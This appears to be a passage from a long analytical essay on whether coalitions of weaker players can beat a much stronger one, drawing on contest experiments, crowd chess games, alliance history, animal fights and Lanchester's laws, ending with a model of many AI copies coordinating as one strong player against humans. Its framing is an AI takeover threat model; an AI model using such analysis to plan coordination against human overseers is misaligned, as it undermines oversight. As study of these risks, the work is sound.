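The 2010 version of *Brothers in Arms* reported that the prospect of fighting each other later over the prize did not discourage allies from fighting the common enemy. But the published version (2013) reports that allies expected the later fight and therefore put less effort into the joint struggle. The published finding agrees with theory. If the second contest is also a lottery with linear costs, each ally's expected gain from an alliance victory, net of effort, is a quarter of the prize, compared with half under a peaceful split. This lowers the alliance's predicted chance of winning from 33 to 20 percent.

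In both versions, the allies' solidarity ended once they had won. In the published version, former allies fought each other even harder than strangers did. The goodwill that makes people contribute to a common struggle may therefore last only as long as they have a common enemy.

Allies can avoid fighting each other over the prize by agreeing on how to divide it. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), victorious allies could share the prize peacefully or fight over it, and they were more likely to fight if peaceful sharing would give one ally more than the other. Allies facing an unequal split anticipated this, and their alliance did worse against the outside enemy. The strongest member of an alliance may feel entitled to a larger share, but demanding it could make the alliance less likely to win.

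Past conflicts can also make it harder for groups to work together. In *The Effect of Conflict History on Cooperation Within and Between Groups* (2014), some groups first competed in a lottery contest. All groups then played a game in which members could contribute to their own group or to a project that benefited both groups. Earlier conflict increased cooperation within groups but reduced it between them. In an alliance of rival organisations, each member might therefore be loyal mainly to its own side.

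### Who chooses to join

In most experiments, people cannot choose whether to belong to a group, but Herbst and colleagues let players in a three-player contest decide whether to form an alliance. The weakly motivated players sought allies, and the strongly motivated ones preferred to stand alone.

Herbst and colleagues also found evidence that choosing an alliance made people work harder. Sheremeta reports that chosen alliances tended to make more effort overall than those the experimenters imposed, even though they attracted less competitive people. In this experiment, the benefit of choosing allies apparently outweighed the harm from attracting free-riders.

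An alliance may be easier to sustain when its members are protecting what they already have, because they have no spoils to divide. *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent* (Deck, Foster and Song, 2012) examined two defenders and an attacker who could strike only one of them. The attacker saw how well each was defended before choosing a target.

If the defenders act separately, each wants to be slightly better protected than the other. If one spends 10 points on defence and the other 11, the attacker should strike the one who spent 10. That defender would therefore prefer to spend 12, which gives the other a reason to spend 13. This arms race uses up most of the value of what they are protecting. An alliance ends the race, so theory predicts that allied defenders will spend less on defence in total and be better off, despite suffering more successful attacks.

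In the laboratory, allied defenders earned more and suffered fewer successful attacks. Theory predicts their savings but not their better protection. A defensive alliance may be worthwhile for weak players who compete with one another to be the less attractive target, even if it adds nothing to their combined strength.

### From laboratory groups to a much stronger opponent

The main experiments on group size did not include a large gap in ability. At Nottingham, a point spent by the lone player counted as much as one spent by a group member, so k was 1. If everyone had spent the same amounts as they did there, but against a lone player with k = 5, the group of four would have won about 29 percent of the time. This lies between the 17 percent that theory predicts for a free-riding group and the 44 percent for four people who each spend as much as the lone player. But people might not spend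 the same amounts against such poor odds, because they might give up or try harder.

Evidence on how people react to poor odds is mixed. Levine and Palfrey's voting experiment supported both the competition effect, in which turnout is higher when an election is close, and the underdog effect, in which supporters of the weaker side turn out at a higher rate than supporters of the stronger side. A lopsided contest could therefore reduce a weak group's effort, although its members could also try harder because they know they are behind.

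Sheremeta describes two studies of contests between groups of unequal strength. Bhattacharya (2015) gave one group either a better chance of winning or a lower cost of effort, and *'Doggedness' or 'disengagement'?* (2015) gave the groups unequal resources. In both studies, members of the stronger group made more effort. Brookins and colleagues (2015) found that total effort was lower when the competing groups were more unequal. If a strong individual behaves like a strong group, a coalition of weaker players would face an opponent who is more capable and also works harder.

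Another limitation is that most groups had only two to six members, too few to show how effort per head changes in a large alliance. In the Nottingham experiment, each member of a four-person group spent half as much as a lone player. If that held for groups of any size, 40 members would match a strong player with k = 20. But if a group's total effort grows only with the square root of its size, which also fits the four-person result, matching that player would take 400 members.

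Existing comparisons of group sizes have not established which pattern is right. Kugler and colleagues found that members of three- and five-person teams contributed almost the same amount each under equal sharing, while Rapoport and Bornstein found less effort per head in the larger group. An experiment that gave a lone player a capability ratio of 5 or 20 and varied the number of opponents from four to a hundred would be much more informative.

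The stakes were also small. Kugler and colleagues paid one dollar for 380 points, so the prize in a round was worth about 39 cents, and an equal share in the five-person team was worth about eight cents. The average student earned $17 for about two hours, plus $5 for turning up. People can afford to be generous to team-mates when it costs a few cents that an experimenter has just given them, but they may free-ride more when contributing means giving up their savings or risking their lives.

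Individual contributions in the same experiment varied widely around the average, with some students giving almost nothing and others everything they had. Under equal sharing, students who gave generously in the smaller team also tended to do so in the larger one. The effort a real alliance makes may therefore depend on how many generous people it has, and few of them may join if the most motivated people prefer to fight alone.

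The experiments on members' efforts that Sheremeta reviews all used linear costs. In theory, groups do much better when the marginal cost of effort rises, as it usually does for people who give their time, so these experiments may understate what groups can do outside the laboratory. They could also overstate it if small stakes and small groups encourage unusual generosity. We can't tell from these experiments which error is larger.

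## Crowds against champions and teams against their best member

In most laboratory contests, effort is money, so a group can add up its members' contributions. Skill is harder to combine. A thousand people playing one side of a chess game still make only one move per turn, and they have to agree on it. Crowds of internet users have played grandmasters this way since 1996, usually by voting on each move.

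Chess ratings measure how far apart the two sides are. Under the Elo system, a player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's can expect an average score of

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. This is the ratio-form contest success function (CSF) with k^r equal to 10^(D/400). A lead of 200 points means odds of about 3 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means odds of 100 to 1. If r were 1 and players' abilities added up, a hundred players could offset an opponent rated 800 points above each of them.

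### Kasparov against the World

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player, faced more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries on a Microsoft games website. The crowd played whichever move got the most votes. Four players aged 14 to 19 recommended moves to the voters. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) says Kasparov had apparently suggested using juniors. Many voters used chess programs, and Kasparov sometimes consulted two colleagues. He won after 62 moves and four months.

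Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, collected the forum's suggestions and refutations in a single tree of analysis, and much stronger players began sending her ideas. From the 10th move to the 50th, the crowd played every move she recommended, including two where the other three advisers all preferred something else. The crowd's play therefore resembled the best-effort impact function, although Krush's analysis was partly the group's work.

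Computer analysis later proved that the crowd could still have drawn after its 50th move. On the 54th, the voters followed Krush and the forum in giving up a pawn, which lost the game. Étienne Bacrot, the highest-rated of the four advisers, had recommended a move that would have drawn. Four moves later, Krush's advice arrived late and the voters chose a different move. Many participants blamed that choice for the defeat, but her move would have lost too.

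Kasparov said afterwards that he had read the crowd's forum during the game. A group that debates in public shows its opponent which replies it has prepared and which it has missed.

### Carlsen and Rozman against larger crowds

Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, drew a similar game against some 143,000 opponents on Chess.com in April and May 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025; Chess.com). The game lasted 32 moves according to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, or 33 according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025). The pieces started in a partly random arrangement, so memorised openings were of little use.

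In its preview, *Announcing* (2025), Chess.com predicted that Carlsen would almost certainly win by a wide margin. The crowd had 24 hours to vote on each move and had five coaches, only one of them a full grandmaster. The preview does not mention computer help. Chess programs are now far stronger than any human, so a few voters who consulted one and argued for its moves could have influenced the result.

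The crowd cast 508,000 votes, about 16,000 per move, so about one participant in nine voted on a typical move. Even at that turnout, if each voter had a thousandth of Carlsen's effective ability and these abilities added up, the crowd would have won 94 percent of the time at r = 1. In the actual game, it nearly lost a piece on the fifth move. *Magnus Vs. The World Update* (2025) reports that the blunder led the early voting until a long team discussion turned enough people against it. The move still got 35 percent of the vote and lost by 700 votes.

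Advice from coaches may have helped the crowd. *Announcing Your Coaches For Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World* promised regular analysis, in a style closer to the 1999 game than to the previous year's. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat about 70,000 people in the previous year's game, and Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* that he needed only 29 days.

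An even larger crowd then lost to a much weaker player. Levy Rozman, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), beat 225,054 people in autumn 2025. This crowd played more like its typical voter than its best member. TarjeiJS reports in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* that the voters ignored much of their two coaches' advice. They were keen to exchange pieces whatever the team discussion concluded, and on the 17th move they made a positional mistake that they had narrowly avoided one move earlier. The coaches' choice won the next vote, but by only 17 votes out of thousands.

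### The wider record of crowd games

Famous games may give a misleading picture, because people remember the ones with surprising results. *The World*, a page in the Chessgames database, lists 26 crowd games played from 1996 to 2014. The crowds won nine, drew nine and lost eight. The list omits a 2014 game in which, as Paul notes, Carlsen beat his home country.

The crowds did worse against the very best players. With the games of 2014, 2024 and 2025 added to the list, Anatoly Karpov, Kasparov, Anand and Carlsen played crowds nine times, winning six games and drawing three. One of the draws was played in 2002, when Carlsen was 11. Deccan Herald (2025) reports that this game attracted nearly 300,000 Norwegians but only a little over 20,000 votes, or about 650 per move.

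Six of the crowds' nine victories in the database came in the Chessgames Challenge, where the crowd also drew four games and lost none. In the other 16 games, crowds won three, drew five and lost eight. The opponents also differed, so organisation may not explain the whole gap, but the Challenge team did beat one former world correspondence champion and draw with another.

Sandler (2011), a member of the team, describes how it worked. More than 5,000 people had registered, and they discussed their plans in private forums. Members with powerful computers analysed positions for those without, and one member built a website where anyone could add to a shared tree of analysis. Both sides could use chess programs. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster and the first opponent the team beat, estimated that the team had played about 200 rating points better than he had, which would give it an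 expected score of 76 percent against him.

If the team had only copied its best computer, it would have had little advantage over an opponent with a similar one. Sandler credits several wins to moves that people found but programs ranked low, including one outside a program's top ten. His account may overstate what the members contributed, but it fits a model in which people and computers complement each other, with people proposing plans and computers checking variations.

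The team also had weaknesses. Many people voted on the opening moves and then stopped voting, which made it hard to follow a consistent opening plan. In one game, two moves tied at 164 votes, and the software chose between them at random. Several of the team's best analysts thought it picked the wrong one. That game also had a faster schedule of one day per turn, which left the team less time to organise. A strong player who can set the pace could exploit this.

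### Can a group outplay its best member?

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, uses Kasparov's victory as the classic example of a limit on group intelligence. He argues that a team of reasonably good players sharing one army in the strategy game StarCraft will lose to one very good player. A company that had to win at StarCraft could hire the best players in the world, but it couldn't play much better than they do.

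Kasparov's victory is weak evidence for this claim, because he was not a member of the crowd. A group can play better than anyone in it and still lose to a stronger outsider. The 1999 crowd may have done so, because at one point the forum found a flaw in an analysis by a group of Russian grandmasters. But nobody measured how well the crowd's best member would have played alone.

Miles also offers a model in which the quality of a person's ideas follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a group always picks its best idea. The best of two ideas then averages 111, the best of a hundred 150 and the best of a thousand 165. (Miles gives lower averages from a simulation, which would fit a standard deviation of about half that.) Each tenfold increase in group size adds less than the one before. A group would need about 2.4 million members for an even chance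 of producing an idea worth 200, and the best idea among seven billion people would typically be worth about 227.

Under these assumptions, a large enough group can match any given idea, but it may have to be enormous. Miles thinks the model is still too favourable to groups, because people's ideas are not independent and the group has to recognise the best one. He cites the program AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. A commentator took the move for a mistake, but it decided the game. A committee would probably have rejected it even if a member had proposed it.

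### What the research on groups compares

Experiments since the 1920s have often found that groups do better than individuals. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reviews several, and they mostly compare a group with a separate individual, which is an easier test than comparing it with its own best member. For example, if each person has a one-in-four chance of solving a puzzle, four people working separately have a 68 percent chance that at least one of them solves it. A group of four can therefore do far better than a typical person without doing better than its best member.

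Part of a group's advantage is that its members can recognise the right answer. In a 1932 experiment by Shaw, groups of four solved logic problems and verbal tasks much more often than individuals did. On the problems nobody solved, someone other than the proposer usually spotted a wrong suggestion. But extra members do not always help. Taylor and Faust (1952) found that pairs and groups of four both beat individuals at twenty questions, but the groups of four did no better than the pairs.

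Groups have the clearest advantage when a task divides into parts. As AI Impacts notes, ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one (the sum impact function), and a hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any of its doctors. Miles accepts that specialists can together achieve superhuman breadth, but his claim concerns tasks such as choosing a strategy, where the parts are hard to separate.

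Averaging can also beat the best member. In a 1924 experiment by Gordon, people estimated the weight of an object, and averaging more people's estimates gave more accurate results. If errors are independent, the average of a hundred people's estimates has a typical error one tenth as large as one person's. A group therefore needs k² members to match someone k times as accurate as each member, the same break-even number as in the CES formula with γ = 2. But if the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.25, no finite number of members can match someone twice as accurate.

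### Voting with independent and shared errors

Suppose each member of a group answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time, and the majority decides. In the last column below, the members all rely on the same source for half of the questions. On those questions they all give the same answer, which is still right 60 percent of the time.

| Members | Independent errors | Same answer on half of the questions |
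|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 80% |

About 40 independent members match an expert who is right 90 percent of the time. If the members rely on the same source for half of the questions, no number of members is enough, because the group can never be right more than 80 percent of the time.

Voting reduces accuracy when a question misleads most people. If each of 101 independent voters has a 45 percent chance of being right, the majority is right only 16 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that percentage further.

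In chess, voters choose among many moves, so a few experts can decide the result if everyone else's mistakes are spread across different moves. Suppose 10 of 100 voters know the best of five moves and the other 90 guess. If the guesses are spread evenly, the best move gets about 28 votes and each of the others about 18. But if more than 29 percent of the guessers choose the same bad move, and the rest split evenly among the other four, the bad move wins. The blunder that nearly won the vote against Carlsen appealed to voters in this way.

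A crowd also has to avoid such mistakes on every turn. A crowd that avoids a losing move on 98 percent of turns will play 40 moves without one in only 45 percent of games. Over a whole game, its moves therefore combine somewhat like efforts under the worst-effort impact function.

### Weaker AI models against a stronger one

The same calculations apply to a team of AI models. Suppose a strong model answers 90 percent of questions correctly and a weak model answers 60 percent correctly, and one run of the strong model costs as much as 21 runs of the weak one. If the weak model's errors are independent, the majority of its 21 answers is right 83 percent of the time, so the strong model is better at equal cost. Models trained on similar data probably share many errors, and copies of one model share even more, which would widen the strong model's lead.

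If a computer can check the answers, as it can with formal proofs, several weak models may outperform a strong one. For example, if each weak model's attempt at a proof succeeds 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one of 21 attempts will succeed 66 percent of the time. That beats a single attempt by a strong model that succeeds half the time. Extra attempts don't help with problems that the weak models can never solve.

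A mixed team can also waste its best member's knowledge. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time, four others are right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right 79 percent of the time, which is worse than the best model alone. The most accurate rule is to follow the best model unless at least six of the weaker ones unanimously disagree with it, so a team with only four should ignore them. To use this rule, the team has to know which model is best, and it might not know if a weaker one argues more confidently.

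These success rates are illustrative. A fair experiment would give the team and the strong model the same budget. It would also record each member's answer before any discussion, so that researchers could tell whether a losing team lacked the right answer or had it and voted it down.

### One board and many fronts

Chess gives each side one move per turn, so extra players can improve the crowd's move but cannot make a second one. In a contest on many fronts, extra players can act at the same time. If each of Carlsen's 143,000 opponents had played a separate game against him at one move a day, he would have had about 0.6 seconds for each move, even if he never slept. He would presumably have lost many of those games, although he was stronger than every opponent. Strong software that can play thousands of games at once would not have this handicap.

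Chess also protects the weaker side in ways that other contests may not. Both sides start with equal forces, and neither can add more. A weaker side that plays soundly can often draw, and Carlsen felt that the crowd never gave him a chance after the opening. A draw counts as half a win in chess, but holding out may be worth much less in a contest where the stronger opponent can keep gaining strength.

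## The record of wars and animal fights

The winner of a war can take the loser's land, taxes and soldiers into the next war, so states that wait too long to combine may face an opponent who has grown with each victory. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected them not to wait. "In international politics, success leads to failure," he wrote in 1988, in a passage that Schweller quotes in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), meaning that a state with too much power provokes others into opposing it. Political scientists call this opposition balancing.

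### Whether states combine against the strongest

Waltz's theory grew out of European history, and few researchers had tested it elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) reports eight case studies that together cover more than 2,000 years, and finds no general tendency towards balance. In several cases one state came to dominate all the others. The companion book, *Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), covers systems ranging from the Greek cities and ancient India to the Americas and East Asia.

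In ancient China, alliances of weaker states failed to stop the strongest one. By the third century BC, Qin was the strongest of seven large states. Its rivals formed several alliances against it and twice pushed it back, but each alliance broke up after the campaign. Qin bribed ministers at rival courts and kept peace with distant states while it attacked near ones. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered all six, one after another. Qi, the farthest away, stood aside until the other five had fallen.

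Wohlforth and colleagues say balancing fails partly because of free-riding and uncertainty about which state is the real threat. Whether a conqueror then dominated depended largely on its ability to govern what it had taken.

The European record seems to support Waltz better. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) examines the last five centuries and finds that European powers often formed coalitions against a state that threatened to dominate the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. As a sea power's lead grew, the coalitions against it became fewer and smaller, and states allied with it more often than against it.

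Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers want access to markets more than the territory of other great powers. A sea power can also be useful against a dangerous neighbour, as Britain was to Austria and Prussia. If either explanation is right, states respond to what a strong player seems likely to do to them, and its strength alone may not unite them against it.

The two studies also measure different things. Levy and Thompson count alliances, while Wohlforth and colleagues examine how a whole system of states ends up. A tally of alliances would count those against Qin as balancing, even though every member lost its independence. States can therefore balance often and still often be defeated.

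In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, the political scientist Daniel Nexon reviews four books on the subject and concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. He thinks a weak version might be defensible without Waltz's predictions about how systems end up.

Some states join the strongest side instead. Schweller argues that they often do this for gain, not only out of fear. Italy, for example, declared war on France in June 1940, when Germany had nearly won and Mussolini wanted a share of the spoils. Such a state behaves like alliance members whom a strong player can win over by promising to pay them after victory.

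### How often allies keep their promises

Members of a coalition may not join the fight. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) reviews estimates of how often states honour their alliances when war breaks out. In the early 1980s, Sabrosky put the figure at 27 percent, and Siverson and King at 23 percent. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, put it at 74.5 percent for 1816 to 1945.

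Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as a promise. The early studies asked whether a state joined its ally's war. Leeds and colleagues read the treaties and found that many did not require this. Some required only neutrality or consultation, and others applied only to certain enemies or regions. Storm's example is the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, under which the United States had to defend members only against communist aggression. When India fought Pakistan in 1971, that treaty did not oblige the United States to help Pakistan, although a separate 1959 agreement did.

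The rate at which states honour their alliance commitments also depends on the period studied. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the count to 2003 in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018), and the rate fell to 50 percent. States honoured 66 percent of their commitments before 1945 and 22 percent afterwards. The rate for defence pacts over the whole period was 41 percent.

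Storm doubts that allies have become so much less reliable. Wars between states have been rare since 1945, so the later sample is small, and it leaves out every alliance that prevented an attack. Suppose 80 of 100 alliances are reliable, and potential attackers can roughly tell which ones. If they attack 4 of the reliable alliances and 10 of the other 20, allies will honour their promises in 4 of 14 wars, or 29 percent, even though 80 percent of all the alliances were reliable.

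The count also excludes help short of war. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys towards islands under Chinese bombardment, and the United States sent Taiwan missiles and artillery. Because the United States did not enter a war, this counts as a broken promise under the usual method. By that method, the United States has not honoured any alliance since 1945.

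Shared values seem to make little difference to how reliable allies are. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* attributes reliability to the strategic situation and a state's opportunities to back out, rather than to whether it is a democracy.

Even by the middle estimates, a coalition would need many more promises than members. If members keep their word half of the time, independently of one another, a group that needs 20 members would have to collect about 48 promises to have a 90 percent chance of getting them. But real allies watch one another, so they are more likely to arrive together or stay away together than this calculation assumes.

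### Who pays for NATO

Allies who do join may still leave most of the expense to others. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied Olson's theory to NATO in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). In their analysis, deterring a Soviet attack was a public prize, so smaller allies could free-ride on the defense the richest member bought for itself.

They therefore predicted that richer members would spend a larger share of their income on defence, and the 1964 figures mostly fit. The United States spent about 9 percent of its national income and Luxembourg less than 2 percent. Across the alliance, the rank correlation between national income and the share spent on defence was about 0.49. Portugal, an exception, was poor but spent heavily because it was fighting colonial wars in Africa, where its allies' forces were no substitute for its own.

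This pattern has held only some of the time since then, and recent figures depart from it again. In 2014, only three members met NATO's target of spending 2 percent of GDP on defense. By NATO's estimates, every member with armed forces met it in 2025. Poland spent about 4.5 percent, Lithuania 4.0, Latvia 3.7 and Estonia 3.4, all more than the United States, which spent 3.2 percent.

All four countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and spending rose fastest after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Doubts about American protection probably contributed too, since a country has less reason to free-ride on a guarantee it does not trust. The United States still accounts for about three fifths of the alliance's total spending, but part of that pays for forces in Asia, so its budget overstates what it contributes to defending Europe.

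### The coalitions against Napoleon

Historians number seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815. France defeated the first five, mostly by fighting their members one at a time.

In 1805, Austria sent an army into Bavaria before its Russian allies had arrived. Napoleon surrounded it at Ulm, where about 25,000 men surrendered in October. In December he beat the Russians and the remaining Austrians at Austerlitz. Prussia had agreed to join them if Napoleon rejected its mediation, but its envoy waited to see who would win. After Austerlitz, Napoleon offered Prussia Hanover, a German state that belonged to the British king. Prussia accepted, and within months Britain declared war on Prussia.

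When Prussia did fight in 1806, Austria stayed out and the Russians were again too far away. Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army in October and defeated the Russians the following June. The tsar then became his ally. In 1809 Austria fought with British money but without another great power beside it on the continent, and lost. Prussia, Austria and Russia together had far more men than Napoleon could have faced at once, but in these campaigns he never had to fight all three together. Under Lanchester's square law, three equal armies that fight one at a time have only a third of the strength they would have together.

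The sixth coalition began after Napoleon lost most of an army of around 600,000 in Russia in 1812. By August 1813, Russia, Prussia, Austria and Sweden were all fighting him at once, with British subsidies. They planned to reduce the effect of his ability by having any allied army that met him in person retreat while the others attacked the forces under his marshals. Napoleon beat the Austrians and their allies at Dresden, but in two weeks the coalition defeated four of his subordinates elsewhere. In October the allied armies converged at Leipzig with about 360,000 men against roughly 200,000 and won.

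The allies also needed a treaty to stay together. At Chaumont in March 1814, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and to make no separate peace, and Britain promised the other three £5 million a year. Napoleon had made this easier by turning down compromise terms in 1813, which left no member with an attractive private deal to accept.

The victors then quarrelled over Poland and Saxony. In January 1815, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with defeated France against Russia and Prussia. Two months later Napoleon escaped from Elba, and the four victors renewed their alliance within weeks. Napoleon attacked the British and Prussian armies in Belgium before the Austrians and Russians could reach them. He defeated the Prussians on 16 June, but they retreated towards their allies, and two days later about 50,000 of them reached Waterloo in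 time to decide the battle.

Better coordination only partly explains the last two victories. Napoleon's losses in Russia had weakened him, and Prussia and Austria had reformed their armies after their defeats, partly on the French model. Because the coalition had all these advantages at once, this one case is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

The size of that advantage is also hard to estimate. Wellington reportedly said that Napoleon's presence on the field was worth 40,000 men. Napoleon had about 73,000 men at Waterloo, so an extra 40,000 would make his army worth about one and a half times its number, which is a capability ratio (k) of about 1.5. But Wellington based his estimate on Napoleon's record of victories, which is what k is supposed to explain.

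### Cortés and his allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants and led an alliance of three cities that drew tribute from much of the region. Cortés besieged and captured the city two years later with about 900 Spaniards and an estimated 75,000 to 200,000 indigenous allies, who made up roughly 99 percent of his army.

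Cortés's most important ally was Tlaxcala, an independent state surrounded by Aztec territory. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards for several weeks in 1519 before joining them. In June 1520, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men as they fled. The survivors were too weak to resist an attack when they reached Tlaxcala.

The Aztecs then offered Tlaxcala peace and an alliance against the foreigners. One Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to accept. Most of the other leaders refused, because the Aztecs had long been their enemies and they did not yet know what Spanish rule would be like. Other cities changed sides over the next year, including a faction in Texcoco, one of the three cities of the Aztec alliance.

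The Spaniards contributed out of proportion to their numbers. Ross Hassig argues in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* (1994) that their horses, guns and crossbows could break open enemy formations for indigenous troops to exploit. Cortés also had thirteen small warships, which cut the island city off from food brought by canoe. The Spanish and indigenous efforts were complements, since the Spaniards alone had failed to hold the city and Tlaxcala alone had never managed to take it. Smallpox also weakened the city before the siege by killing a large part of its population, including its new ruler.

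Tlaxcala, its local allies and the Spaniards formed a coalition of weaker players that defeated the Aztecs, the strongest state in the region. A few decades later, the war looked like a case of divide and rule, because the local states on both sides had become subjects of Spain. Tlaxcala kept some land and privileges, though less than it later claimed Cortés had promised. Its leaders were right about which player was strongest in 1520, but they misjudged which would be strongest afterwards, since the Spaniards could bring in more men, horses and ships from across the Atlantic.

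The sources make it difficult to tell how much the Spanish and the Tlaxcalans each contributed. Cortés wrote his letters to impress the Spanish king, and the Tlaxcalans later recorded their own part to defend their privileges, so no one can reliably estimate k for a Spanish soldier from these events.

### Larger groups of animals

Biologists studying animal fights can weigh and count the fighters and sometimes repeat the fight. In *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* (2026), Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of conflicts between groups of the same species, including wolves, lions, hyenas and meerkats. Larger groups won more often than chance in 25 of the studies. That was true of 80 percent of the studies of territorial fights and 69 percent of the studies of fights over food or other resources. Seven studies found no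 effect of group size, and in one, on vervet monkeys, the smaller group won more often.

Gareta García and colleagues analysed records of wild vervets in South Africa. The largest group was most often spread over more than 100 metres, and the smallest over 20 to 50 metres. A group was more likely to win when it was less spread out than its rival. The researchers suggest that a large group cannot all feed in one tree, so when a rival appears, some members are too far away to help in time. They think theorists have paid too much attention to cheating and too little to the difficulty of gathering a group together.

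The review counts each study once, however many fights it contains, and does not measure how much larger the winners were. Animals also avoid fights they expect to lose. *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* (Wilson, Britton and Franks, 2002) used playback experiments to study when wild chimpanzees will approach strangers. Its model, based on Lanchester's square law, predicts that chimpanzees will enter a contest between groups only if they outnumber the other side by at least 1.5 to 1. If so, records of actual fights contain few in which a small group of strong animals fought a large group of weak ones.

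### Testing Lanchester's laws

Since 1993, biologists have used Lanchester's laws to explain many features of animal conflict. In *Ant wars*, for example, Whitehouse and Jaffe found that leaf-cutting ants send large soldiers against a simulated vertebrate but rely on numerous small workers in territorial battles with other ants. *Multi-Phase Defense by the Big-Headed Ant* describes army ants attacking much bigger defenders in groups of four to six, and most defenders could do little alone against such a group.

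Such observations are consistent with the square law but do not test it. Cerny and Blumstein (2018) note that earlier work on dominance between species had tested only corollaries of Lanchester's laws. Researchers have checked the square law against casualties in human armies, and Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003) report in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals* that the data generally do not support it, even where many soldiers could attack one.

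They also explain why Lanchester's model should overstate the value of numbers among animals. Lanchester had guns in mind, and a gun does not stop incoming bullets. Jaws and claws injure an opponent and also keep it away, so a strong animal kills faster and dies more slowly. And when many animals surround one, some may hardly be able to reach it.

Their more general formula makes a group's strength proportional to

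(individual ability)^s × (number of fighters)^m.

The square law sets s at 1 and m at 2, and the linear law sets both at 1. If ability protects as much as it kills, s is 2. The number of weak fighters needed for each strong one is then k^(s/m), where k is the ratio of their killing abilities. They model crowding separately. In the table, attackers who outnumber their opponents three to one reach half of their maximum killing rate. The results, rounded up, are:

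| Kind of fight | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Square law | 5 | 10 |
| Square law with crowding | 9 | 36 |
| Linear law | 20 | 100 |
| Linear law, ability also protects | 400 | 10,000 |

Clifton, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, staged 27 battles in small dishes between workers from different colonies in Costa Rica. They set 40 termites against 10, 25 against 25, and 10 against 40, and recorded the deaths over time. If the fighters are equally able, 40 termites that kill 10 opponents should lose one or two of their own under the square law and 10 under the linear law.

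The larger side's advantage was smaller than the square law predicts, and videos of the battles did not show the mechanism Lanchester assumed. Individual termites killed more effectively when nestmates were nearby, which gave the larger side more than a proportional benefit. An exponent on numbers between 1 and 2 would fit this pattern. All the fighters were ordinary workers of one species, so the experiment shows how numbers matter but provides little evidence about large differences in ability.

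### Strong soldiers and difficult ground

Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) tested fighters of unequal strength in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*. They began with the computer game Age of Empires II, in which every soldier of a given type has the same strength. According to ZME Science, one elite knight easily beat a single swordsman but began to lose when five or more attacked together. *Ant warfare*, Lymbery and colleagues' own account of the work, reports that nine knights on open ground could defeat up to 50 swordsmen, between five and six each. On a map where water channelled the attackers into narrow gaps, they could defeat up to 70, nearly eight each.

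The researchers then put 20 Australian meat ants into plastic containers with up to 200 Argentine ants. A meat ant is almost four times as long as an Argentine ant and nearly 40 times as heavy, and it wins any one-on-one fight. Some containers were bare, and others had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips, as the theory predicts for ground where a large army cannot surround its enemy.

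Terrain may help explain why Argentine ants, which are invasive in Australia, do well on disturbed land, where people have cleared away leaves and branches. Lymbery and colleagues suggest that putting natural debris back could favour the larger native species. However, in an experiment with fire ants (*Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat*), colonies had the same total weight but different numbers of workers, and those with many small workers suffered about the same losses in tunnels as in the open. The square law implies they should do better in the open.

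Fea and colleagues (2020) found that in battles between computer-controlled fighters in a war game, a fighter with improved weapons had a large advantage in a duel, but the advantage shrank as more fighters joined. When they instead made one fighter weaker than the rest, extra fighters helped it.

According to ZME Science, the meat ants won every battle, even when outnumbered ten to one, and terrain affected only how many of them died. Winning at those odds puts k above 10 if the linear law applies and above 100 if the square law does. To find the break-even number, the researchers would have had to keep adding Argentine ants until the meat ants lost.

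## Observed cooperation among AI agents and among human institutions

In the ant battles, 20 strong fighters faced up to 200 weak ones, so the strong side also had to act as a group. A much more capable AI could be in a similar position. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and several companies have models of similar ability. These AIs amount to one strong player only if they cooperate.

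### One strong player or many

To extend the worked example on free-riding, let the strong side consist of m copies, each with a capability ratio of k. The prize is public on both sides, costs are quadratic and r is 1. The break-even number of weak players then depends on which side coordinates:

| Strong copies | Weak players | Break-even number | With m = 100 and k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-ride | Coordinate | k√m | 100 |
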